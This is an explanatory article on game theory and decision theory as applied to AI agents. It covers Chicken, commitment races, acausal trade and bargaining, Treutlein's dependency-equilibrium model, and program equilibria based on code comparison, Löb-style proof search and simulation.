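# Acausal bargaining between AI systems and the pressure to commit early

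## Games of conflict, commitments and predicted choices

In acausal bargaining, agents settle a conflict of interest without communicating, which is why it is called "acausal". Each agent reasons about how the other decides, and acts on what it expects the other to do. Much of the interest in the idea comes from people who study AI, since others might closely model a computer program or copy it.

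In acausal bargaining, if others predict an agent and adapt to what they predict, the agent may do better by fixing its position early, before it has thought for very long. Two agents who both do this can end up with positions that clash. The idea of acausal bargaining and this worry about early commitment both draw on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and on a long dispute among philosophers about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice.

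### Chicken

Two drivers, Ann and Ben, head towards each other on a narrow road. Each can Dare (keep going straight) or Swerve. Each most wants to keep going straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Payoffs are numbers that show how much each driver likes each outcome. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben Swerves | Ben Dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann Swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
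| **Ann Dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

The drivers' payoffs add up to 6 in each of the three outcomes without a crash, so they disagree only about how to split that total. If they crash, their payoffs add up to −18.

Analysis usually starts by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. Chicken has two "pure" equilibria, in which neither player chooses at random. If Ben Dares, Ann's best reply is to Swerve, because 1 is better than −9. If Ann Swerves, Ben's best reply is to Dare, because 5 is better than 3. So "Ben Dares, Ann Swerves" is an equilibrium, and by symmetry so is "Ann Dares, Ben Swerves". Both Swerving is not an equilibrium, though it seems like a decent compromise, because either driver could gain 2 by Daring while the other Swerves.

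There is also a "mixed" equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. Suppose Ben Dares with probability p. Ann then expects −9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 14p from Daring and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p from Swerving. These are equal when p is 1/6. Ann should Dare if p is lower and Swerve if it is higher, so she is willing to randomise only when p is exactly 1/6. The same goes for Ben. When both Dare with probability 1/6, they crash in one game out of 36, and each averages about 2.67, a little less than the 3 they would get by both Swerving.

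The 1/6 depends on the payoffs. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) test language models on a version where both drivers get 0 if both give way and −10 if they crash. If only one gives way, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium of this version, each driver goes straight 10% of the time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), describes the same game with two countries that can each mobilise over territory, and points out that improving the loser's payoff lowers the risk of war. In Ann and Ben's game, raising the payoff for giving way from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of Daring from 1/6 to 2/13.

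Game theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect. The argument for using equilibria, as Myerson (2009) explains it in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, is that the players could not all believe a prediction that is not an equilibrium, because at least one of them would then want to do something else. This argument is very strong when a game has one equilibrium, but when there are three, it gives no way to choose among them. The payoffs don't settle the choice either, since the game is the same for both drivers. A rule that treats the drivers alike and uses only the payoffs has to pick the mixed equilibrium, which is the one in which the cars sometimes crash.

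John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to find a rule that would pick a single equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. According to Myerson, the economist Thomas Schelling replied that any theorist could see his own rule as self-enforcing once everybody had accepted it. Schelling thought that people choose an equilibrium using whatever draws their attention to one outcome, such as custom, history or some small difference between the players. Theorists call such an outcome a focal point. Property can create one. If Ann and Ben can each claim something valuable or defer, and both understand that it is Ann's, she claims it and Ben defers, and neither has a reason to do otherwise. Without that understanding, they are back to randomising. With a prize worth 99 and a fight that costs each of them 1, each would claim 99% of the time and gain nothing on average. Agents with no shared history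 presumably have far fewer focal points to rely on than neighbours do.

### Dividing ten dollars

In Chicken the players move at the same time, but in the ultimatum game one player goes first. Ann proposes how to split $10, in whole dollars, and Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, both get nothing.

Many splits are Nash equilibria. Say Ben plans to refuse anything under $6. If Ann expects this, her best offer is $6, and the plan costs Ben nothing because she never tests it. But suppose she offers him $1 anyway. Refusing now costs him a dollar. If Ben does whatever is best for him at that moment, he accepts, and if Ann can predict this, she offers $1 and keeps $9. Selten's refinement of Nash equilibrium, subgame perfection, rules out plans that rest on threats a player would not carry out when the time came.

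Ben is in a weak position because he can still accept a low offer. If he had made himself unable to accept less than $9, and Ann had known this before she made her offer, she would have done best to offer $9 and keep $1.

### Giving up options

Schelling made this point about bargaining well before the refinement existed. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that it came to him as a graduate student, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He made the full argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), where he argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice, provided that he can't get it back.

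One of his examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" does little, because the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. He would walk away, so the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

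The version for Chicken is cruder. Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Ben can see. She can no longer Swerve, so Ben now chooses between −9 and 1. He Swerves, and Ann gets 5, which is more than she could count on before she gave up her steering.

A step like this, which fixes one's later behaviour even where one would later prefer to change it, is a commitment. It works only if it binds. Schelling noticed that the seller can get around the house buyer's bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. A spare steering wheel under the seat would undermine a commitment in the same way if Ben knew about it.

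The other side also has to learn of the commitment in time. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. Face to face, whoever says them first wins, because the other person can only accept or refuse the offer, and accepts. If they bargain by letter, and the words bind from the moment of signing, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. There is then no sale, though both would have preferred one. The equivalent in Chicken is both drivers throwing out their steering wheels at the same time, which gives each a payoff of −9. A bargainer can even benefit from being unreachable, because a commitment they can't hear about can't deter them, as long as the other side knows they can't hear about it.

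In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling borrows from law the doctrine of the "last clear chance", which puts responsibility for an accident on whoever could still have prevented it. A strategist wants to leave that chance to the other side. Gandhi's followers could stop trains by lying down on the tracks because, past a certain point, only the driver could still prevent the deaths.

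The other side also has to adapt, as the train driver must be willing to brake. Ben may not have seen Ann throw out her wheel, may have thrown out his own, or may have decided beforehand to ignore anything she does. Suppose there is a probability q that he will Dare whatever he sees. Throwing out the wheel then gives Ann an expected payoff of 5(1 − q) − 9q, or 5 − 14q. If she were instead visibly certain to Swerve, Ben would Dare and she would get 1. Throwing out the wheel is better for her than that only if q is below 2/7, or about 29%.

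DiGiovanni (2023) says in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that people easily forget this last condition. A bargainer who settles on a demand without waiting to see the other side's does so to avoid exploitation. It would be odd for that bargainer to feel sure that the other side hasn't reasoned the same way.

### The responsive agent

Commitments work best against a "responsive" agent, one that takes others' commitments as given and then does what is best for itself. Ben is responsive when he takes the $1 and when he Swerves to avoid a car with no steering wheel.

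The definition follows *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), which calls such agents "consequentialists" in a narrow sense. These agents choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about, even if somebody removed the good ones on purpose. Kokotajlo calls them cowards, because they give in to credible threats, and also bullies, because they readily threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. A responsive agent may refuse a demand to protect its reputation, if giving in once would invite more demands. But it won't make itself worse off by refusing merely because the demand was unfair. When two such agents play a game of Chicken, each has a reason to commit before the other does, which is the source of what Kokotajlo calls a commitment race.

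### When someone can predict the choice

So far, the players have learned about each other by observation. They can also predict each other by reasoning, and the standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player an extra $1,000 whatever the other does, so the textbook advice is to defect. But two players who follow that advice get $1,000 each, when they could have had $1,000,000 each by cooperating.

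In a variant of this game, the other player is a psychological twin, who reasons in the same way from the same considerations. The two players sit in separate rooms and can't affect each other. There are three well-developed answers to whether a player should cooperate.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Her choice does not affect her twin's, and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so a causal decision theorist and her twin both defect.

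An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had chosen. Cooperating is good news because it means that the twin almost certainly cooperates too. Even if the other player is only a near-copy who makes the same choice 80% of the time, the agent can expect $800,000 if it cooperates and $201,000 if it defects. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of a matching choice is above 50.05%.

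Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one thing can compute. Two working calculators will give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. The agent chooses the output that would turn out best given that its twin is computing the same function, so it cooperates. It does not cooperate with a player who doesn't share the function. For example, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that it defects against a causal decision theorist.

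The last two theories agree about the twin but disagree about other cases. In one, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. On the standard reading, an evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure.

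A predictor, however, may be doing something close to that. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which visibly holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one. The other two theories favour taking only the closed box. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is the same problem as the twin's dilemma, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the predictor as having a twin of the agent inside her mind.

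None of this is settled. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory and refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks that their account is wrong and that taking both boxes is clearly right. The functional theory also has a gap that its sympathisers admit. The twin's choice does not physically depend on the agent's, so the theory needs to explain how one piece of reasoning can "logically" depend on another. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that this would take something like a formal theory of logical causality. Without one, it's hard to say how much a rough likeness between two agents should count for.

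The two camps do agree about commitment. If an agent can bind itself to take one box before the predictor makes her prediction, Schwarz writes, it is uncontroversial that it should. The quarrel is about an agent that has not bound itself, and whether it should act as if it had. (An agent that does so, by following the policy that looked best before it learned some piece of information, is called "updateless".)

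This was long a philosophical curiosity for humans. Kundu and colleagues argue that it is much less of one for AI agents, because two of them may use the same decision-making module.

A twin would make Chicken easy as well. If Ben is certain to choose as Ann does, the only possible outcomes are 3 each and −9 each, so an evidential or functional decision theorist Swerves. But Ben may be able to predict Ann without being like her. Suppose he is a responsive agent who foresees her choice and then does what is best for himself. Ann then gets 1 if she Swerves, because he Dares, and 5 if she Dares, because he Swerves, so an evidential or functional decision theorist in her place would Dare.

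## What acausal bargaining is

In acausal bargaining, agents who do not communicate settle which of several possible outcomes to bring about, each acting only on predictions of the others. For example, suppose Ann and Ben must each choose whether to Dare or Swerve without first seeing or signalling to the other. They still have a conflict to settle, but each has only a prediction of the other to go on.

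"Settling" means only that the agents' choices fit together. If Ann Swerves because she expects Ben to Dare, and Ben Dares because he expects her to Swerve, they have settled on 1 for her and 5 for him, even though neither made an offer and no court would enforce the result. If each expects the other to Swerve, both Dare and the bargaining fails.

The agents may meet after they choose, as the drivers do. In *Acausal Trade* (2019), Stuart Armstrong contrasts a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of yourself in the next room with one against a copy in another universe. You will interact with the first copy once you have both decided, but never with the second. Both cases are acausal in the sense above, since nothing passes between the players before they choose.

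### Trade, coordination and offers

Most writing on the subject is about acausal trade. LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the discussion, describes this as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* calls it "speculative". The concept of trade covers whether both sides can gain, but not how much each of them gets. Armstrong's introduction, *Acausal trade* (2017), sets that question aside by stipulating that a fair deal benefits both agents equally.

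Acausal bargaining is about the question Armstrong set aside, which is how to divide the gains from an acausal trade. In *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, Adam and Becky play the ultimatum game for $100, with Adam proposing the split. Adam could keep $99 and give Becky $1, or they could split the money evenly. Either split leaves both better off than no deal and would count as a successful trade, but Adam prefers the first and Becky the second.

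Agents can also have trouble coordinating when they have no conflict. Two drivers who meet on a wide road both want to pass on the same side, but neither cares which side it is. Conflict and coordination problems can also occur together, as in an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023). Two players agree that each should end up with 1 point, but many pairs of actions would produce this result. If they pick actions from different pairs, one player can end up with 2.5 points and the other with −0.5.

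The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled ordinary bargaining as two players who take turns to propose a division, with some chance after each refusal that the talks collapse. A player who asks for too much finds out and, if the talks continue, can ask for less in the next round. In acausal bargaining nobody hears a refusal, so a player who asks for too much doesn't learn to ask for less.

### From superrationality to acausal trade

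The idea grew out of attempts to justify cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The philosophers Davis and Horgan discussed the basic argument in 1977 and 1981, and Hofstadter (1983) named it "superrationality" in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*. He used the word to mean cooperation between people who expect each other to reason alike.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld simplifies an experiment that Hofstadter ran on his friends and colleagues. Twenty people each receive a letter and must reply C or D without consulting anyone. Replying C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and replying D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by replying D, but everyone gets $38 if they all reply C and only $5 if they all reply D. The letter also tells the recipients that they all think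 in similar ways about problems like this one. Oesterheld concludes that they should reply C, because someone who replies C should expect more of the others to do the same.

In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, an oil trillionaire called Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. In LessWrong's version, any of them may ask for a billion dollars, but Platonia pays only if exactly one person asks. If they all reason alike and choose without randomising, either everybody asks or nobody does, and nobody gets paid. Their best strategy is for each to ask with probability 1/20, and even then exactly one person asks only about 38% of the time. Each would like to be the one who asks, but because they reason alike, they have no way to choose who it should be.

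Gary Drescher later developed the idea for agents who are merely similar, and who can use facts about their own behaviour to predict what the others will do. The 2012 account on LessWrong does not require the agents to be similar. They can have different goals and ways of thinking, as long as each can somehow predict the other well. Each agent then acts as the other's predictor, as in Newcomb's problem.

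Treutlein uses separate names for cooperation based on similarity between agents and cooperation based on agents simulating each other, and he thinks that probably only superhuman AI systems could manage the second. But he sees no fundamental difference between the two kinds of cooperation. An agent that asks what a similar agent would do in a slightly different position faces much the same questions as one that simulates an unfamiliar agent.

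### How the reasoning goes

LessWrong illustrates acausal trade with two agents, one whose goals mainly need time and one whose goals mainly need space. If the time agent ends up somewhere with plenty of space but little time, it can achieve little for itself but a lot for the space agent. The reverse holds for the space agent somewhere with plenty of time but little space. Both would do better on average if each worked toward the other's goals whenever its surroundings didn't suit its own.

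The time agent first needs a reason to think the space agent exists. Somebody might have told it, or it might work this out itself. People expect there to be other people with situations and desires like their own, even without having met them. LessWrong suggests that a superintelligence might similarly expect other superintelligences to exist, because intelligence is useful for almost any goal.

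The time agent then has to predict the space agent's policy, the rule that determines what it will do in each situation it might face. Predicting a single action isn't enough, because helping benefits the time agent only if the space agent's policy is to help those who would help it. If the space agent would help no matter what, the time agent can take the help and give nothing back. If it would never help, the time agent gets nothing in return for helping.

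Even that policy doesn't benefit the time agent unless the space agent can predict the time agent in turn. LessWrong also relies on prediction to answer the objection that an agent could cheat by backing out at the last moment. A good enough predictor would foresee this and would not have helped.

Mutual prediction makes the reasoning circular, since what Ann should expect of Ben depends on what he expects of her. Treutlein points out that an agent therefore can't first work out what the others will do and then choose its best reply. It already has to make choices while it is forming its beliefs. If Ann resolves to Dare whatever happens, and Ben can predict this, her resolution changes what she should expect from him. (Programs that read each other's code make the circle precise enough to study, and some agents might do better by refusing to model the other at all.)

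The agents also have to work out which outcomes they could bring about together, which requires each to know the other's goals and options. According to LessWrong, an agent with complicated goals may be unable to identify any particular partner worth trading with, but it could spread its favours over many possible partners, weighted by how likely each is to exist.

Finally, the agents have to settle on one outcome. When the time agent lands somewhere with plenty of space, it could use all or half of the place for the space agent's goals. Many such arrangements would leave both agents better off than if they ignored each other.

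### When the agents favour different rules

Economists have long studied this last step. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a bargaining problem by the set of payoffs the players could reach together and a disagreement point, which is what they get if they fail to agree. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the feasible divisions.

Suppose Ann and Ben both get 0 if they don't agree. If they do agree, Ann's payoff x can be anything from 0 to 100, and Ben can get at most y = 100 − 0.3x. So Ben can get up to 100 if Ann gets nothing, and up to 70 if she gets her maximum of 100.

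The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. If Ann gains x, Ben gains 100 − 0.3x, and the product x(100 − 0.3x) rises until x is about 167. Ann can't get more than 100, so the rule gives her 100 and Ben 70.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed the main alternative in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Their rule gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have got. Here both could have got 100, so they must get equal amounts. Setting x equal to 100 − 0.3x gives each about 77.

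Each rule follows from a short list of conditions that sound reasonable. Both lists require that the players waste nothing, that the rule treats them alike, and that the units of each player's payoffs don't matter. Nash added the condition that removing options the players would not have chosen should not change the result. Suppose we remove every outcome that gives Ben more than 70. Ann can then have 100 while Ben has 70, and nobody would propose anything else. By Nash's condition, this must also have been the right answer before we removed anything.

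Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped that condition and instead required that a player not lose out when its own options improve. Under their rule, the outcomes we removed helped Ben. Because he could have had as much as 100, his share rises from 70 to 77, even though he never gets the 100.

Say that Ann favours Nash's rule and Ben favours the other, as their interests would suggest. She demands 100 and he demands 77. If she gets 100, there is only 70 left for him, so the demands clash and both get nothing. If each must settle on one of the two rules and demand the share that it assigns, they are playing this game, with Ann's payoff first:

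| | Ben demands 70 | Ben demands 77 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann demands 77** | 77, 70 | 77, 77 |
| **Ann demands 100** | 100, 70 | 0, 0 |

This is very close to Chicken. Ann should demand 100 if she thinks there is less than a 23% chance that Ben will insist on 77. Ben has less to gain from insisting, so he should do it only if he thinks there is less than a 9% chance that Ann will insist on 100. If both are confident enough that the other will give in, they will both insist and lose everything over a disagreement about fairness.

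*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that any bargainer who is unsure about the other side has to weigh a better deal against the risk of refusal, and that this sometimes leads to incompatible demands. These failures to agree come from the players' incentives, so general advances in AI may not remove them.

Perhaps clever agents would all converge on one rule. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is the more likely focal point because it is simple and has more support from models of actual negotiation. For example, in Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the chance that talks collapse after each refusal shrinks to zero. Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers about it on Google Scholar, though he admits this may only be because Nash published first and is more famous.

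This seems a weak reason to expect strangers to agree. Nalebuff (2019) compares splitting the gains equally with splitting the sacrifices equally, where a sacrifice is how far a player falls short of the best it could have hoped for. He finds that any argument for one rule can be reworked to support the other. The choice of rule doesn't matter in the original game of Chicken, because the players' positions are identical and both rules give each player 3. It starts to matter when their positions differ, as they usually will.

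### Treutlein's model

Treutlein built his model for a proposal by Oesterheld. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but have other goals. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little left where you live. You could do 1 unit of good by your own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere. Doing the second is evidence that agents who reason like you, in places with a lot of suffering, will reduce it for your sake.

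The model needs a notion of equilibrium that allows for such evidence. A Nash equilibrium does not, because it holds the others' actions fixed, so Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. These start from a joint probability distribution over everybody's actions. For each of its possible actions, a player asks what the others will probably do given that it takes that action. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player might take has the highest expected payoff on this reckoning. (An action with probability zero gives nothing to reckon from, so the formal definition gives every action a small probability and lets the surplus shrink towards zero.)

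In Chicken, it is a dependency equilibrium for both players to Swerve. Suppose Ann believes that if she Swerves, Ben will almost certainly Swerve too, and that if she Dares, he will Dare with probability 1/6. Her expected payoff is then about 3 from Swerving and 2.67 from Daring, so she Swerves. If Ben has the matching beliefs about her, he Swerves as well.

Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every player as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. If a Nash equilibrium serves as the disagreement point, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions both qualify, because neither leaves any player worse off than at that point. In Chicken, all three outcomes without a crash qualify. The theorem shows that agents could consistently hold beliefs that lead them to the Nash solution, but not why they should hold those beliefs rather than others. Treutlein acknowledges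 this limitation for dependency equilibria in general.

The model also shows when cooperation is worth the cost. Suppose there are n agents with two possible sets of goals, and agents with the same goals act alike. Let a be what an agent contributes to its own goals, and b what an agent with the other goals contributes to them. If an agent thinks that any other agent shares its goals with probability p and has the other goals with probability q, its expected payoff is

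a + (n − 1)(pa + qb).

In one of Treutlein's examples, p and q are both 1/2. A selfish agent produces 3 points for its own goals and none for the others, while a cooperative agent produces 2 for each. With two agents, each can expect 4 points if both cooperate and 4.5 if both are selfish, so even perfectly correlated agents should be selfish. With ten other agents, cooperation gives 22 and selfishness gives 18. Cooperation becomes better because each additional agent adds half a point to its expected benefit, while an agent that cooperates gives up only one point however many others there are.

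When n is large, almost everything depends on p and q. Treutlein works out the gains from cooperation for agents who divide their resources between the two sets of goals, with diminishing returns on both. If payoffs grow with the square root of the resources spent, the Nash solution improves on selfishness by √(1 + (q/p)²) − 1. He also looks at payoffs that grow with the logarithm of resources, where returns diminish much faster. His formulas give these gains, taking a billion units of resources for the logarithmic case:

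| Probability that another agent has the other goals | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

Armstrong had earlier called the pattern in the middle column a "double decrease". As agents grow more doubtful that the others exist, they expect less help and also give less. At 25%, each agent spends only a tenth of its resources on the other goals. So modest doubt can destroy most of the gains, unless returns diminish very quickly. This assumes that the agents start from the same prior beliefs and agree on the Nash solution. Treutlein warns that dropping the shared prior could reduce the gains further or invalidate the analysis.

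### Default actions and coalitions

The agents can apply the Nash solution only if they know what would happen without a deal (the disagreement point). Agents who never negotiate have no obvious disagreement point. One candidate is that everyone pursues their own goals, and another is that everyone carries out whatever threat would most improve their share.

The choice of disagreement point can matter a lot. In one of Treutlein's two-player games, the Nash equilibrium gives both players 3. The second player could instead threaten an action that gives the first −3 and itself 2. If this threat sets the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. The first player then does worse than if nobody had tried to compromise, yet this outcome is also a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to let such threats count,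 but he leaves open which disagreement point is right.

With more than two agents, some may prefer a deal that leaves the others out. In another of his examples, the Nash solution gives three players 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The third player gets the most while doing little for the other two, who could get 5 each by dealing only with each other.

Another example has no stable compromise if the default is that everyone pursues their own goals. That default gives the three players 5, 5 and 15. If all three cooperated, they could get 6, 6 and 17. But the first two could get 8 each by cooperating only with each other, which would leave the third with 5. No feasible outcome gives the first two 8 each and the third the 15 it would get by default. Treutlein takes this as strong evidence that pure self-interest is the wrong default. Under a more pessimistic assumption about what outsiders do to a coalition,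 he proves that a stable outcome always exists in games like these, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions. That outcome may leave some players worse off than if everyone had been selfish.

### Objections to acausal reasoning

Causal decision theorists deny that a correlation between two players' choices gives either player a reason to cooperate. In the twin's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever her twin does, and Schwarz thinks this is enough to show that she should defect.

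The usual reply is that agents who cooperate end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on how you compare agents. Among agents who already face a given choice, those who follow causal decision theory do best. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime might want something else, but the best design would still depend on the agent's surroundings, since somebody could punish agents who don't follow causal decision theory. He adds that an engineer who wants cooperation can get it by making agents care about each other. If a player cares about her twin's payoff as much as her own, cooperating is never worse than defecting. This would work in Chicken too, because an agent who cared equally about both drivers would never lose by Swerving. But this approach removes the conflict between agents, so it doesn't help those whose goals still clash.

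Another, more technical reply draws on *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which notes that for certain programs that reason about each other, it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects. Neither program can therefore treat the two choices as independent. Schwarz could accept this and still deny that one choice gives a reason for the other.

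Even if the causal theorists are right, acausal bargaining is still possible, but it can reach fewer outcomes. A causal decision theorist can still Swerve because they predict that Ben will Dare. But Treutlein proves that when players' actions are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria. In Chicken, this leaves the two equilibria where one driver gives way and the mixed equilibrium, and rules out an equilibrium in which each driver gets 3.

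Someone unsure which decision theory is right might still act on evidential decision theory when much more is at stake if that theory is true. Treutlein mentions this argument, which comes from William MacAskill and colleagues. It has some force when an agent's choice is evidence about what a vast number of others will choose, but much less when it is evidence only about Ben's choice.

Another objection is that an agent, unlike a driver sharing a road, may have no way of knowing that the other exists. A reply on LessWrong is that the agent needs only a probability that the other exists, and that people already care about strangers they will never meet and even about things that may not exist. This answers the complaint that such trade makes no sense, but judging by Treutlein's figures, the gains could still be tiny.

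The most serious objection for bargaining seems to be that agents who differ may be too weakly correlated. How much correlation they need depends on the game. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's experiment, replying C costs $5 and is worth it only if it raises each of the other nineteen participants' probability of replying C by more than about 13 percentage points. With 199 others, 1.3 points would be enough. This is partly why Oesterheld applies the idea to a very large universe. He thinks it matters little between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide.

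Two agents in conflict can't rely on large numbers, and correlation may even work against them. Suppose Ann favours the Nash solution, which happens to suit her. If Ben reasons as she does, he might also favour the Nash solution, or he might favour whichever rule suits him, in which case their similarity leads them to clash. Treutlein lists as an open problem whether anyone can rigorously justify the inference "if I choose the Nash solution, others probably will too". Agents that can predict each other accurately don't need that inference, but each then has to predict an agent that is also predicting it.

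## How programs can respond to each other's reasoning

In game theory, a program game gives mutual prediction an exact meaning. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input and then picks an action for the player. The programs exchange no messages, so each can respond only to what it works out from the other's text.

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The term comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld traces the setting itself to about 1984 and says that people have reinvented it about three times since.

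Program games assume that each player can read the other's program and that the program they read is the one that will run. Submitting a program is therefore a commitment, but the program's action can depend on the other program. The programs must also finish running, so Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops.

### Comparing the code

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If Ann and Ben both submit it, both cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier each gets $1,000,000. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program defects, and the most he can get is $1,000. Defecting would still earn Ben an extra $1,000 if Ann's action were fixed, but her action now depends on which program he submits.

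This method requires only the ability to compare two files, but the files have to match exactly. Both programs will defect if one file has a stray comment or a different wording of the same rule, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Ann and Ben would have to agree on a text beforehand, which agents who never communicate can't do. Copies of a single AI system might match without arranging anything.

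### Searching for a proof

A more forgiving program would look at what the other program does and ignore how it is written. One such program, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). Nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will too, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

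Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, as long as they can search through long enough proofs. This result is harder to see, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it seems that both searches should fail and both copies should defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

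The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If P is provable, both searches find a proof and both copies cooperate, so P is true. The system can prove this from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so the searches succeed.

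The proof of the theorem relies on a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P is true". Logicians have a standard way to construct such sentences. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable.
2. Combining this with L itself, the system can prove P.
3. If P is provable, then P is true. (For DUPOC, the code guarantees this.)
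4. So if L is provable, P is true. This is just what L states, so we have proved L.
5. Since L is provable, P is true.

The system can carry out all of these steps itself, so it can prove P.

A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of at most k characters. If k is too low, the program can miss even an easy proof. Critch and colleagues give the example of proving that a program that always defects will defect, which nobody could do in 10 characters, though a billion should be plenty. The proof that two copies of DUPOC cooperate has to mention k, but writing down a number takes only as many characters as it has digits. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and fits once k is large enough. The two programs can have different limits and different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the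 other will.

Löb's theorem can also produce bad outcomes. If two copies of a program each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, both defect, even though the program sounds friendlier than DUPOC. A proof that both will defect would cause both to defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Similarly, if Ann and Ben both submit programs that Swerve unless they can prove that the other will Dare, both programs Dare.

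Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC plays against the friendlier program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked out the answer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the friendlier program cooperates.

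It's unclear how much of this applies to actual AI systems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about the other agent, but doesn't know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

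### Simulating the other program

A program could simulate the other program and copy what it does, instead of proving anything about it. But if both programs do this, each waits for the other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this by having the program cooperate with a small probability, say 5%, and simulate the other program the rest of the time.

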